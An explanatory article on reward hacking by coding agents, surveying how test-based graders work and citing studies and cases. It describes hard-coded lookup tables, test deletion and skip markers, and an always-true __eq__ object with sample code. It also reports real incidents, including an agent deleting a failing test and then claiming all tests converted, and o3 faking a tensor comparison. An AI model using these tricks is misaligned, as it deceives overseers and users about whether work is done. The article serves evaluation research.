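# How coding agents cheat their tests, and why the same exploits recur across seeds and prompts

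## How coding agents are graded, and how exploits are usually tested for

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a programming task. Developers train and compare these agents largely on tasks that a program can grade. The agent changes some code, a set of tests runs, and the results determine the score. This method scales because nobody has to read the code, but for the same reason an agent can sometimes get a good score without doing the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists the known ways to do this: modifying or deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status.

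Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. The grader consists of the tests, the program that runs them (the harness), and the rule that turns their results into a score. An exploit is a particular trick for reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from specification gaming, which is any case where a system meets the letter of its objective but misses the purpose. Reward hacking is narrower because it targets the measuring mechanism.

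### From issue text to score

*SWE-bench* (2023), an early and much-copied benchmark, has 2,294 tasks built from issues that the maintainers of 12 Python projects had already fixed. Each task combines the issue text, a snapshot of the code from before the fix, and the tests from the maintainers' change. At least one test must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. For example, if a user reported that a `median` function gives wrong answers for lists of even length, that test could be `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5`. Other tests, such as those for lists of odd length, already passed before the fix and must keep passing.

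These are unit tests, short programs that run one piece of code on a known input and check the result. *SWT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for test-writing, counts a test as failed if running it throws an error and as passed otherwise. The `assert` line throws an error if its comparison is false and otherwise does nothing. A pass therefore means only that the test threw no error, so it doesn't show whether any code computed a median.

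The agent receives the issue and the snapshot. In the loop Gui describes, a program sends the task to the model, which replies with a request to open a file, edit it or run a command. The program carries out the request, adds the output to the history and sends the whole history back. The run ends when the model replies without a request. Gui, like many engineers, calls this program the harness, but from here on the word means only the program that runs the tests. Agents can often run some tests, called visible tests, as they work, but they can't access the hidden tests before scoring.

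In *SWE-bench*, the harness then resets the code to the snapshot, installs the project, applies the maintainers' tests and the agent's edits, runs the tests, and saves their output to a log. A parser written for that project reads the log and marks each test as passed or failed. A test missing from the log counts as failed. The task counts as solved only if every listed test passed, so a partial fix gets no credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) uses the same rule and counts partial fixes, fixes that break something else, and unusable patches all as failures.

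Writing a parser for every project is tedious, so many graders read an exit code instead. This is the number a process returns to the operating system when it ends, and by convention 0 means success. *Exit codes*, a page in the documentation of the Python test runner pytest, lists seven values, including 0 if all tests ran and passed, 1 if some failed, and 5 if pytest found no tests. *SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds two lines to each test script, one to store the exit code and one to print it after a fixed marker, which the grader then looks for. The researchers checked 2,085 logs by hand, and the exit code was right every time. But their pipeline builds datasets and validates them with the maintainers' own fixes, so the check didn't cover code written just to obtain a 0.

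The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the pipeline to one short function. It writes the candidate code and the tests into the same temporary directory, runs pytest with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if the exit code is 0 and 0.0 otherwise. The comments warn that a production system needs a hardened sandbox. The submission runs in the same process that grades it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) calls the default pytest grader leaky because pytest executes code that the model wrote and loads files that the model supplied.

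Some newer designs separate the agent more fully from the checks that grade it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) runs each check in a separate container, on a copy of the agent's workspace. This keeps the agent itself away from the check, but the check still has to execute the agent's code.

### Training on the score

The same number can serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. For language models, the reward had usually come from a second network, the reward model, trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that network with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise. It named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For code, the verification function is normally a test suite.

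*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) writes the aim of such training as maximising

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)],$$

where x is a programming problem, y is a program that the model π with parameters θ writes for it, and R is the reward. Conventionally R is 1 if y passes every test and 0 otherwise; a variant pays the share of tests passed. Either way, R is whatever the grader returns, and the issue's author has no term in the formula.

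*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends test results as a reward partly because nothing can fool a test suite, "assuming tests are well-written". The claim depends entirely on that assumption. The book also points out that the same code gets the same reward every time, which keeps the noise of human judgement out of training. This is broadly true, but it also means that a deterministic grader that rewards a wrong program once will reward it every time.

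### The older check: change a detail and run it again

People who evolve robots and virtual creatures in simulation ran into reward hacking long before coding agents existed. Artificial evolution scores a population of candidates with a fitness function, breeds new candidates from the best, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of what goes wrong.

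In one experiment, three researchers wanted simulated agents to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They reshuffled the roles every generation so that evolution could not build in the answer. Some networks still scored well, despite having almost no connections and ignoring most of their sensory input. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could do well by reversing its most recent result. Randomising the order solved the problem.

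The standard check for an exploit, in its simplest form, is to change something that should not matter to an honest solution and see whether the score drops.

Researchers in evolutionary robotics tested for exploits by moving controllers from simulation to a real robot. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved neural-network controllers in simulation for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot, and then ran them on the real machine. They ran the simulation without noise, with the noise they had measured on the real sensors and motors, and with double that amount. One controller from the noise-free runs scored well by circling its arena with turns of exactly ninety degrees. It was blind on one side, but this didn't matter in simulation because its turns were perfect. The real Khepera never turns exactly ninety degrees, so it hit things.

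The researchers scored how closely the robot's real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour, out of ten. For obstacle avoidance, the average was 8 with realistic noise in the simulation, 6.2 with no noise and 6.8 with double the realistic level. These averages are only a rough guide, because the scoring was subjective and each setting had five runs. One light-seeking controller had evolved to depend on the doubled noise, which occasionally pushed both its sensors over a threshold at once and drove the simulated robot forward. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

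A controller can also exploit noise that is always present. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that every simulator feature with no counterpart in reality should vary from one trial to the next, so that a controller relying on it would perform unreliably and be selected against. This works as long as the varied versions have nothing in common that a controller could use, which Jakobi concedes may be very difficult to ensure.

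Coding graders generally fail that condition. Give an agent a thousand different issues and it may well meet the same harness a thousand times.

The older check can fail in simulators too, because it works only if it changes the thing being exploited. Lehman and colleagues also recount how Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that computed motion in crude steps. Errors built up when parts moved fast, and creatures that twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors and shot through the water. The same flawed arithmetic was used in every trial, so there is little reason to think a new starting position would have stopped them, and Sims had to patch the simulator.

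A case from program repair in the same collection looks much more like a modern coding exploit. GenProg, a system that evolves patches for buggy programs, scored each candidate by how close its output came to a target stored in text files. One candidate deleted the target files. With nothing to compare against, the test function gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. A different random seed might have changed which candidate deleted the files, and when, but the test function would still have given perfect scores once they were gone.

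### What can change between runs, and what should happen

Testing whether a coding agent's exploit still works with another seed can mean several things. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a process. That process could be sampling the model's output, training the model, or generating a benchmark's tasks, as in Thaman's benchmark. Prompts, models and graders can also change.

| What changes | What differs from run to run | A flaw in the grader |
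|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | The random choices as the model writes its output | Stays |
| Prompt wording | The instructions, for instance a ban on cheating | Stays |
| Task | The issue, the code and the expected outputs | Stays if it lies in shared machinery; memorised answers stop matching |
| Model | The agent itself | Stays |
| Training seed | The course of a training run, and so the habits it leaves | Stays |
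| Grader | The tests, the harness or the scoring rule | May go |

Experiments usually cover only part of this list. Hu and colleagues, for example, use five framings of the prompt, four models and two graders.

It also helps to split the hacking rate into an attempt rate p, the probability that an agent tries an exploit in a given run, and a success rate q, the probability that the exploit earns the score once tried. The probability that a run is hacked is then p × q. A 5% hacking rate could mean that the agent tries an exploit in 5% of runs and always succeeds (p = 0.05, q = 1), or that it tries in half of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts (p = 0.5, q = 0.1).

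The two rates can be very different. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 combinations of agent and model on 20 very long programming tasks, 1,300 runs in all, and used a language model to help rate each run for suspicious conduct. In 13.8% of runs the agent did something that looked like an exploit, such as probing the checks, and in 10.2% the submitted work contained the bypass. None of these runs earned the reward, so p was well above zero while q was zero or close to it. No successes in about 133 submitted exploits is still compatible with a true success rate of around 2%.

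Measuring q takes care because an agent can tamper with a test and also solve the task, so Thaman scores correctness and exploitation separately. Hu and colleagues count a hack as confirmed only if the submission contains a known exploit mechanism, passes the leaky grader and fails a stricter one. Ordinary logs often don't help. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of 456 agent runs, found that almost no attempt could be linked to the final score using the runs' native records.

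The same study found that the conditions that made an exploit possible existed before the run began, so the weakness did not depend on the agent. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%.

If an exploit relies on an accident of a simulator, q falls when the simulator's details change. For an exploit of a fixed grader flaw, q should therefore stay near 1 under a new sampling seed, a reworded prompt, another model or a fresh training run, and fall only when the grader changes. It may be slightly below 1 because a weaker model may write a broken exploit. This prediction also assumes that the grader behaves the same way each time. If the grader draws new test inputs for every run, memorised answers should fail because part of the grader is already changing. A correctly written exploit that worked on one seed and failed on the next,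 with the grader unchanged, would be evidence against the prediction.

We can't tell from any of this how large p is. If an agent never thinks of ending the test process early, or thinks of it and declines, even a completely unprotected grader will record no hacks. Agents also attempt exploits that can't succeed. When Gui removed every trace of the official fixes from a sandbox, nearly every model tested still looked for them.

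## Hard-coding the expected outputs

The most direct way to pass a test without doing the task is to find out the expected outputs and write code that recognises the test inputs and returns those outputs without computing them. Engineers call this special-casing or hard-coding. The agent doesn't tamper with the grader, so the harness runs the real tests on the agent's code, every comparison is true, and pytest ends with a genuine exit code of 0.

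### From the tests to a lookup table

Suppose ten visible tests check the `median` function. An agent that special-cases them first collects the ten inputs and their expected outputs, usually by reading the test file. If it can't open that file, it may still be able to run the tests and copy the expected values from the failure messages. It then writes a function that stores these pairs and returns the stored output when an input matches. For all other inputs, the function can return any constant.

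```python
ANSWERS = {
    (7,): 7,
    (1, 3): 2,
    (2, 9, 4): 4,
    (1, 2, 3, 4): 2.5,
    (5, 5, 5): 5,
    (10, -2): 4,
    (8, 1, 6, 3, 2): 3,
    (0, 0, 1, 1): 0.5,
    (100, 1, 50): 50,
    (-3, -1, -2): -2,
}

def median(values):
    return ANSWERS.get(tuple(values), 0)
```

Each visible test checks one line of this table, so all ten pass. But `median([4, 3, 2, 1])` returns 0, even though the table has the same four numbers in ascending order. For a list that isn't in the table, the function is right only if the true median is 0. That happens between 7 and 8 times in 1,000 for three whole numbers drawn at random from −100 to 100, and never for positive numbers.

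The score on the visible tests is

$$S(g) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{x \in V} \mathbf{1}[g(x) = f(x)],$$

where V is the set of visible inputs, |V| is their number, f is the correct function and g is the submitted one. The term in the sum is 1 if the two functions agree on x and 0 if they don't. Nothing in this formula is random. V contains the same ten lists on every run, so the table scores ten out of ten on every run.

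With another sampling seed, the agent might write a chain of `if` statements instead of a dictionary, or it might write a function that actually computes the median. The seed can change the attempt rate p, but any complete copy of the ten answers gets full marks.

A table of hard-coded outputs is useless on the next task, but an agent can reuse the method of reading the tests and storing their expected outputs. It can also skip the storing and submit code that opens the test file at runtime and looks up the answer. Unlike the table, that code would still pass if the test cases changed, as long as the new ones were in the same readable file.

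### Less obvious forms

Real cases are often messier than a ten-line table. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), the safety report released with those models, includes several. In one, Opus 4 was working on a query parser and couldn't derive the size of 10 that a test expected when one argument consisted of two spaces. It added a branch that set the size to 10 for that argument and kept a general formula for the rest. It wrote, "This is clearly a hack," but submitted the hack after a couple more attempts.

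A branch can also depend on which test is running. In another of these transcripts, a test expected the version string "2.3.4.5" to cause an error, although Opus 4 had worked out that the string was valid. The model wrote code that inspected the call stack, the list of functions currently running, and raised the error only if that test's name was on it. Code can also branch on the name of a fixture, a file or object that the tests load. For example, a function could pass a test by returning a stored total whenever it receives `sample_invoice.csv`, but it would fail if the file were renamed.

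Agents can also hard-code a bug fix. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, lists this as a reward hack. The patch adds a branch that uses a threshold or literal value to treat the issue's own example differently, and leaves the defect in place. For the `median` bug, that could be a single line returning 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4.

Code can contain no stored answers and still be wrong on most inputs outside the tests. Suppose every visible test for `median` happened to use a list in ascending order. A function that took the middle element without sorting the list would pass them all, then fail on average for four out of five shuffled lists of five different numbers. A reader could not tell from the code whether the agent had noticed the pattern in the tests or had forgotten to sort.

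### What Anthropic reported in 2025

Anthropic had described special-casing earlier in 2025, in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, under the heading "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". The model occasionally special-cased when working as a coding agent, for example in Anthropic's Claude Code. Most often it returned the expected test values directly, though it sometimes edited the tests to match its output. It often labelled the special cases with a comment. It typically added them after several general solutions had failed, especially when requirements conflicted or an edge case was hard to cover in general code. How often it special-cased therefore depended a good deal on the task's difficulty.

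Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing missed it because it was rare in normal use and appeared late in long sessions. Automated classifiers, which scan transcripts for particular behaviours, found it in the training records. The company added partial mitigations before launch and advised developers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for warning signs, such as many rounds of edits and test runs on one file.

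Anthropic monitored the training of the Claude 4 models more closely, made the training environments harder to exploit and matched the instructions more closely to what it rewarded. It reported that hard-coding fell by an average of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4, compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The individual measurements vary much more than these two averages do.

| Rate of reward hacking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
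|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone tasks, by classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Hack-prone tasks, by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, no warning | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with a warning against hard-coding | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

On the hack-prone tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 improves on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 91% as measured by the classifier, but by only 48% as measured by the hidden tests. Hidden tests also catch unintentional bugs, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the older model, because Anthropic picked these tasks from ones that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to game. Still, all six rows show the same trend.

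The impossible tasks have no honest solution, for instance because a test contains a bug. One asks for a function that takes a formula as text and integrates it over a range. Anthropic planted an error in the fourth test, which expects 0.152621 instead of about 0.8427. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct integrator, couldn't get the fourth test to pass, and then added special cases that return the expected answers for all four tests. In the code Anthropic published, these special cases check the formula but ignore the range, so the function now returns one third for the integral of x² over any interval, although from 0 to 2 it should be about 2.67.

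When the prompt warned against hard-coding, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still stored an answer for the faulty test and called its solution "reasonably general". Opus 4 heeded the warning and told the user that the test was wrong. Its overall rate with the warning is less impressive than Anthropic first thought, since the company later corrected the figure from 5% to 19%. (The caption to its results still describes a more than ninefold reduction. The corrected figures give a factor of about 2.7.)

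The rate is still above zero in later models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems and 20.0% with a warning. The problems may differ from those of 2025, so the two sets of figures are only loosely comparable.

### Hard-coding on solvable contest problems

Anthropic tested only its own models, on problems it did not release. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a public benchmark that gives agents opportunities to reward hack, and ran agents from several companies on it. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and gave each agent ten minutes in a directory with four files it could read and edit: the problem statement, a template for the solution, the test cases with their answers, and the script that ran the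 tests. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous, mostly because the grader accepted only one of several valid answers. On the other 145, hard-coding was rare. Codex with GPT-5 did it once, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did it three times, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hard-coded four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large, and it fits Anthropic's observation that special-casing tends to follow repeated failed honest attempts.

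In the three Claude Code cases on unambiguous problems, the agent stored only a few of the answers, and at least two of the submissions failed the visible tests. A lookup table passes the tests only if it is complete, so searching for hacks only among passing submissions will undercount attempts.

Gabor and colleagues also ran seven models through a second agent program, common to all of them, which makes the models easier to compare. On the unambiguous problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a notably high rate of reward hacking, which independently supports Anthropic's account of that model. Anthropic's later reasoning models hacked less, but the set of problems was fixed, and Gabor and colleagues note that the hacking may have shifted to harder problems as the models improved.

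They used three detectors. One flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Another flagged changes to the test files. The third was a language model judge that read the problem and the final code, but not the test cases, and classified the solution as reward hacking, a heuristic or legitimate. A person then reviewed everything the detectors flagged.

The judges did best. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks, while GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors. The held-out tests added little. Of the 14 submissions they flagged across the three agents, seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three heuristic solutions from Claude Code passed every held-out test. The held-out cases came from the same pool as the visible ones, so a shortcut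 that fitted a lopsided pool could pass both sets of tests.

These results probably make judges look somewhat better than they are. Reviewers only spot-checked the submissions that no detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would usually count as clean. Contest solutions are also short and self-contained, and Gabor and colleagues point to concurrent work in which judges did substantially worse on tasks from *SWE-bench*. Held-out tests did reliably catch plain hard-coding on the unambiguous problems, where no hard-coded solution passed all of them.

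### Longer programs and a wider gap

A different kind of hidden test gives a much larger signal. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 tasks that involve building a whole program, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a SQL database, the visible tests try joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The written specification requires these combinations, and a reference program for each task passes both sets. The measure is the gap

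$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

the difference between the shares of visible and hidden tests that a program passes.

The researchers ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they paired with several models. Each worked inside a search program that repeatedly asked for improvements and scored the results on the visible tests. Nearly all ended close to full marks on those tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for models with weaker general knowledge. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three search methods. More search steps did not reliably close the gaps, and in several settings they widened the worst ones.

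The gap also grew with the length of the reference program. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length is a crude predictor (R² = 0.21), and some short tasks were hard too.

The most blatant exploit came from Codex on the C compiler task. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, the standard compiler on the machine, and stored each program's output in a 2,900-line hash table, keyed by a fingerprint of the source text. The submitted "compiler" computed its input program's fingerprint, looked up the stored output, and generated machine code to print it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Adding a comment to a test program would normally change the fingerprint and defeat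 the lookup.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program discarded this better program and kept Codex's table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. Epoch AI hides the end-to-end tests in MirrorCode, its benchmark for rebuilding programs, to rule out this kind of table.

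Deliberate exploits like this one were rare in *SpecBench*. Much more often, agents wrote pieces of code that worked individually but failed when combined. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had created. Zhao and colleagues call this feature isolation and include it in the reward-hacking gap, though they write that the agent was not deliberately hacking.

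### Overfitting and honest mistakes

That is a broad use of the term. In machine learning, overfitting means fitting the training examples better than new ones, and it doesn't require any intention to cheat. A programmer who tests each feature separately can easily write a database that fails when features are combined. Other results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gap partly measures difficulty. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap for one SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25. They also examined a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, for a different test suite. Its gap was 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. The tests used in its development contained only valid programs, so this seems more like a blind spot than a hack.

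Gabor and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly. They count stored answers and altered tests, but put heuristic solutions in a separate category of misaligned behaviour. One of Claude Code's heuristics tried every possibility for inputs of size three or less and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most of the large tests probably had that answer. Including heuristics raises Sonnet 4's hacking rate from 4.5% to 25.3% of runs, by the GPT-5 judge's count. Gabor and colleagues also note that stored values can be legitimate, since programmers often precompute difficult cases. They cleared a Claude solution that contained a list of expected outputs, because it had computed the answers properly and used the list only to match the number of decimals the grader required.

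*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of intent by checking submissions against the task description. Its system looks for a new test of something the task requires that the reference solution passes and the agent's fails. Among 4,487 submissions that had passed the tests of five benchmarks, it found such a test for 34.4%. Some of these submissions were plainly hacks. In one task, a compressed snapshot had to be smaller than another, and the official test compared only their lengths, so the agent cut off the end of the compressed file, which made it short enough but invalid. Other failures were ordinary oversights, such as a list operation that went wrong only when a list was assigned to itself in reverse. The 34.4% is the rate of wrong passes of both kinds, so the rate of special-casing must be lower. If the task description had left a requirement unclear, Yao and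 colleagues attributed the failure to the description rather than the agent.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) report a harder case in *Building to the Test*. They asked two agents to rebuild a data table component for web pages as a reusable library. In 12 of 18 runs, the agents could run 222 tests, which reported only each test's name and whether it passed. The tests ran against a demonstration page, because a library has no visible behaviour until a page uses it. In seven of those 12 runs, the agent put at least some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page and left the matching part of the library unused or missing. All seven runs passed 221 or 222 of the tests. In one of them, the researchers replaced the library's column-resizing code with code that did nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed.

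This counts as reward hacking under the definition used here, which depends on the score and the task, because the agents were asked to deliver a library and got nearly full marks without delivering a complete one. Ma and colleagues say it is neither cheating nor reward hacking, because the tests were sound and the agents could not see their source. It isn't special-casing, because no answers were memorised and the page computes its behaviour even for inputs outside the tests.

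An agent's transcript can sometimes show whether hard-coding was deliberate when the final code is ambiguous. If a model writes a working integrator and then adds stored answers, the hard-coding was deliberate. A comment naming the test is also strong evidence of intent.

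## Editing tests, faking comparisons and exiting early

Hard-coded answers get past a grader that works as its developers intended. An agent can also use harness tampering, which means changing the tests, the comparison inside them or the process that runs them so that failing work gets a passing score. If the tampering succeeds, the submission can return anything and still pass, so the agent doesn't need the right answers, as it would for a lookup table.

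Sakana AI reported an earlier case in August 2024. Its system, The AI Scientist, used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and turn the results into papers. According to the developers' account in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, each experiment had a two-hour limit. When one experiment reached it, the system raised the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, it added a command that made the experiment script launch itself, and each copy launched the next. Someone eventually had to step in, according to *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper on the system.

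This is a weak example of reward hacking because editing experiment code was the system's job, and it may have treated the time limit as just another setting in that code. A longer limit also doesn't make a failed experiment look successful. But as in the later cases, the agent could edit the rule meant to constrain it.

### Test files the agent can write

A grader that runs the tests in the agent's own workspace relies on those files still being the ones the developers put there. If the agent has write access, nothing guarantees this. Suppose the agent has failed to fix `median`, which still returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, so that this test fails:

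```python
def test_even_length():
    assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5
```

The agent could weaken the assertion to `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) is not None`, which passes whatever number the function returns. It could change the expected value from 2.5 to 3. It could also delete the test, or put the marker `@pytest.mark.skip` above the function so that pytest lists the test without running it.

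Skip markers let developers exclude tests that don't apply, such as Windows-only tests on a Mac, so pytest doesn't count a skipped test as a failure. If nine tests pass and the agent skips the tenth, the run ends with exit code 0, as it would if the agent skipped all ten. A related marker, `xfail`, declares that a test is expected to fail, so the exit code stays at 0 when it does.

If nine out of ten tests pass, deleting the failing one raises the pass rate from 90% to 100%. Pytest doesn't keep a record of how many tests there used to be, so its exit code reveals the deletion only if the agent deletes every test. Pytest then returns 5, the code for finding no tests.

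The agent can keep a test from running without opening the test file. Pytest reads settings from files such as `pytest.ini`, and a line there can exclude a test by name or point pytest at a different folder.

Whether these exploits work depends on which copy of the tests the grader runs. If the grader replaces the test files with its own copies just before scoring, the agent's edits to those files disappear. Edits to a settings file or a shared helper module can survive unless the grader replaces those too.

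Gabor and colleagues gave their agents write access to both the test cases and the script that ran them, but the agents seldom used it. On the 145 unambiguous problems, Gemini CLI altered the test files once, and Codex and Claude Code never did. All three agents hard-coded answers on the nine ambiguous problems, but none edited the tests. Gemini CLI also deleted test files on five problems after its solutions had passed. Gabor and colleagues think it had probably learned in training to delete its own temporary files, and they don't count these deletions as reward hacking.

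The one run with altered test files also passed the held-out tests. Comparing visible and held-out scores would not have revealed the tampering, so to catch such changes, a benchmark has to check the files themselves.

### What the Qwen Team found in its training runs

Alibaba's Qwen Team studied a much larger range of behaviour in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team ran an automated review of its Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at training tasks built from real changes to GitHub projects. They looked for seven behaviours that might let an agent pass the tests without debugging the code in the intended way, then calculated how often the runs with each behaviour passed.

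| Behaviour | Share of all runs | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing a patch by reasoning about the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the harness or its settings | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Searching outside sources for information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |
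| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| *All runs* | | *60.0%* |

Runs that changed the harness had the lowest pass rate in the table, more than 18 points below the average. If these changes reliably fooled the grader, the pass rate should be close to 100%. Multiplying the two columns shows that about 3.4% of all runs changed the harness and passed, and about 1.7% changed the tests and passed. Some of those runs may have passed because their code was correct.

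The Qwen Team takes the low pass rates as a sign that its hardened environment had removed much of the advantage of cheating. That may be part of the explanation, but the hardening it describes consisted of removing later commits from the projects' histories and cutting off the network where a task didn't need it. These measures hide the official fix, but they wouldn't stop an agent from editing `pytest.ini`. Agents may also start changing tests when a task is going badly, in which case the pass rate would be low with or without the tampering. The table can't show which explanation is right because it doesn't compare runs on the same task.

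The published cases also suggest that many of the flagged runs were innocent. In the example of test tampering, which comes from the web framework Django, the agent recalled an instruction that it didn't have to modify the tests, then created a new test file to reproduce the bug. Many programmers would do the same. The Qwen Team worries that such a file could affect the grading if the agent left it there.

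In the example of harness tampering, the agent was working on the web browser qutebrowser. It planned to add a marker to skip certain tests on versions of an underlying library where the new feature couldn't work. This is what skip markers are for, and the Qwen Team itself says reviewers have to distinguish tampering from legitimate changes.

In a third, more telling case, an agent working on a Go project was deciding whether to restore the original `config_test.go`, which would make the tests fail. It considered whether it was meant to restore the file anyway, "because the grader might have patched the tests" or might be running its own. By then it was choosing its patch based on what it expected the grader to do. The Qwen Team's label for all seven behaviours, "hacking-susceptible", is fair, and the shares in the table probably overstate how often the model cheated.

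### A deleted test in ordinary use

In everyday programming there may be no grader, and the person who reads the agent's summary decides whether the work is done. Deleting a test can mislead that person too.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own programming work. In one session, an agent had to update a project's integration tests, which check that several parts of a program work together, as part of its task. The agent couldn't convert one of the tests in `resume_test.go`, so it deleted that test. It wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. In its summary, it then wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick and listed 16 converted tests in that file.

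Language-model judges rated every session for overselling (claiming more success than the work supports) and monitor evasion (weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission). A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

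The 1.8% (roughly 86 sessions) is the rate of overselling, which includes every kind of misleading claim about the work. Deleting a test is only one way to end up making such a claim, so the figure isn't a rate of test deletion. The two collections also differ too much for a single "real use" rate to mean much. Zhang warns against using these data to compare models, since each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

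### Comparisons in a shared process

Locking the test files doesn't protect the comparison inside them. To run a test of `median`, pytest imports the agent's code into its own process, where the code has access to the same memory and the same loaded libraries as the test. The test's author wrote `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5` on the assumption that `==` means equality. In Python, though, the object on either side of `==` can supply its own definition. A programmer can create a class, which is a new type of object, and give it an equality method named `__eq__`:

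```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def median(values):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

When the test runs, Python calls `median`, which ignores the list and returns an `AlwaysEqual` object. To evaluate `==`, Python calls that object's `__eq__` method with 2.5 as `other`. The method returns `True`, so the `assert` line raises no error and pytest records a pass. Pytest runs every test and exits with code 0, and the test file is unchanged.

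Reversing the comparison doesn't help. For `2.5 == median([1, 2, 3, 4])`, Python first tries the number's equality method, which can't handle an unknown type, and then falls back on the object's method. Allowing for rounding errors with `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == pytest.approx(2.5)` doesn't help either, because Python calls the left-hand object's method first.

A test that does arithmetic on the result would catch this version. `abs(median([1, 2, 3, 4]) - 2.5) < 0.001` throws an error because `AlwaysEqual` doesn't define subtraction. But a class can also define subtraction, addition, powers and length. No positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³, yet a checker that only evaluates that expression will accept three objects whose class defines powers, addition and equality so that the result is always true.

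METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model faked a comparison while being tested by METR, which evaluates the abilities of advanced AI models. The scoring function compared o3's result with a reference result in PyTorch, a library for computing with large arrays of numbers called tensors. o3 supplied a special tensor that had the expected shape and number type, so it would pass the preliminary checks, and whose equality operator returned true for every element. The tensor needed memory for only one element. According to o3's own description, this avoided the demanding computation entirely and took about zero milliseconds.

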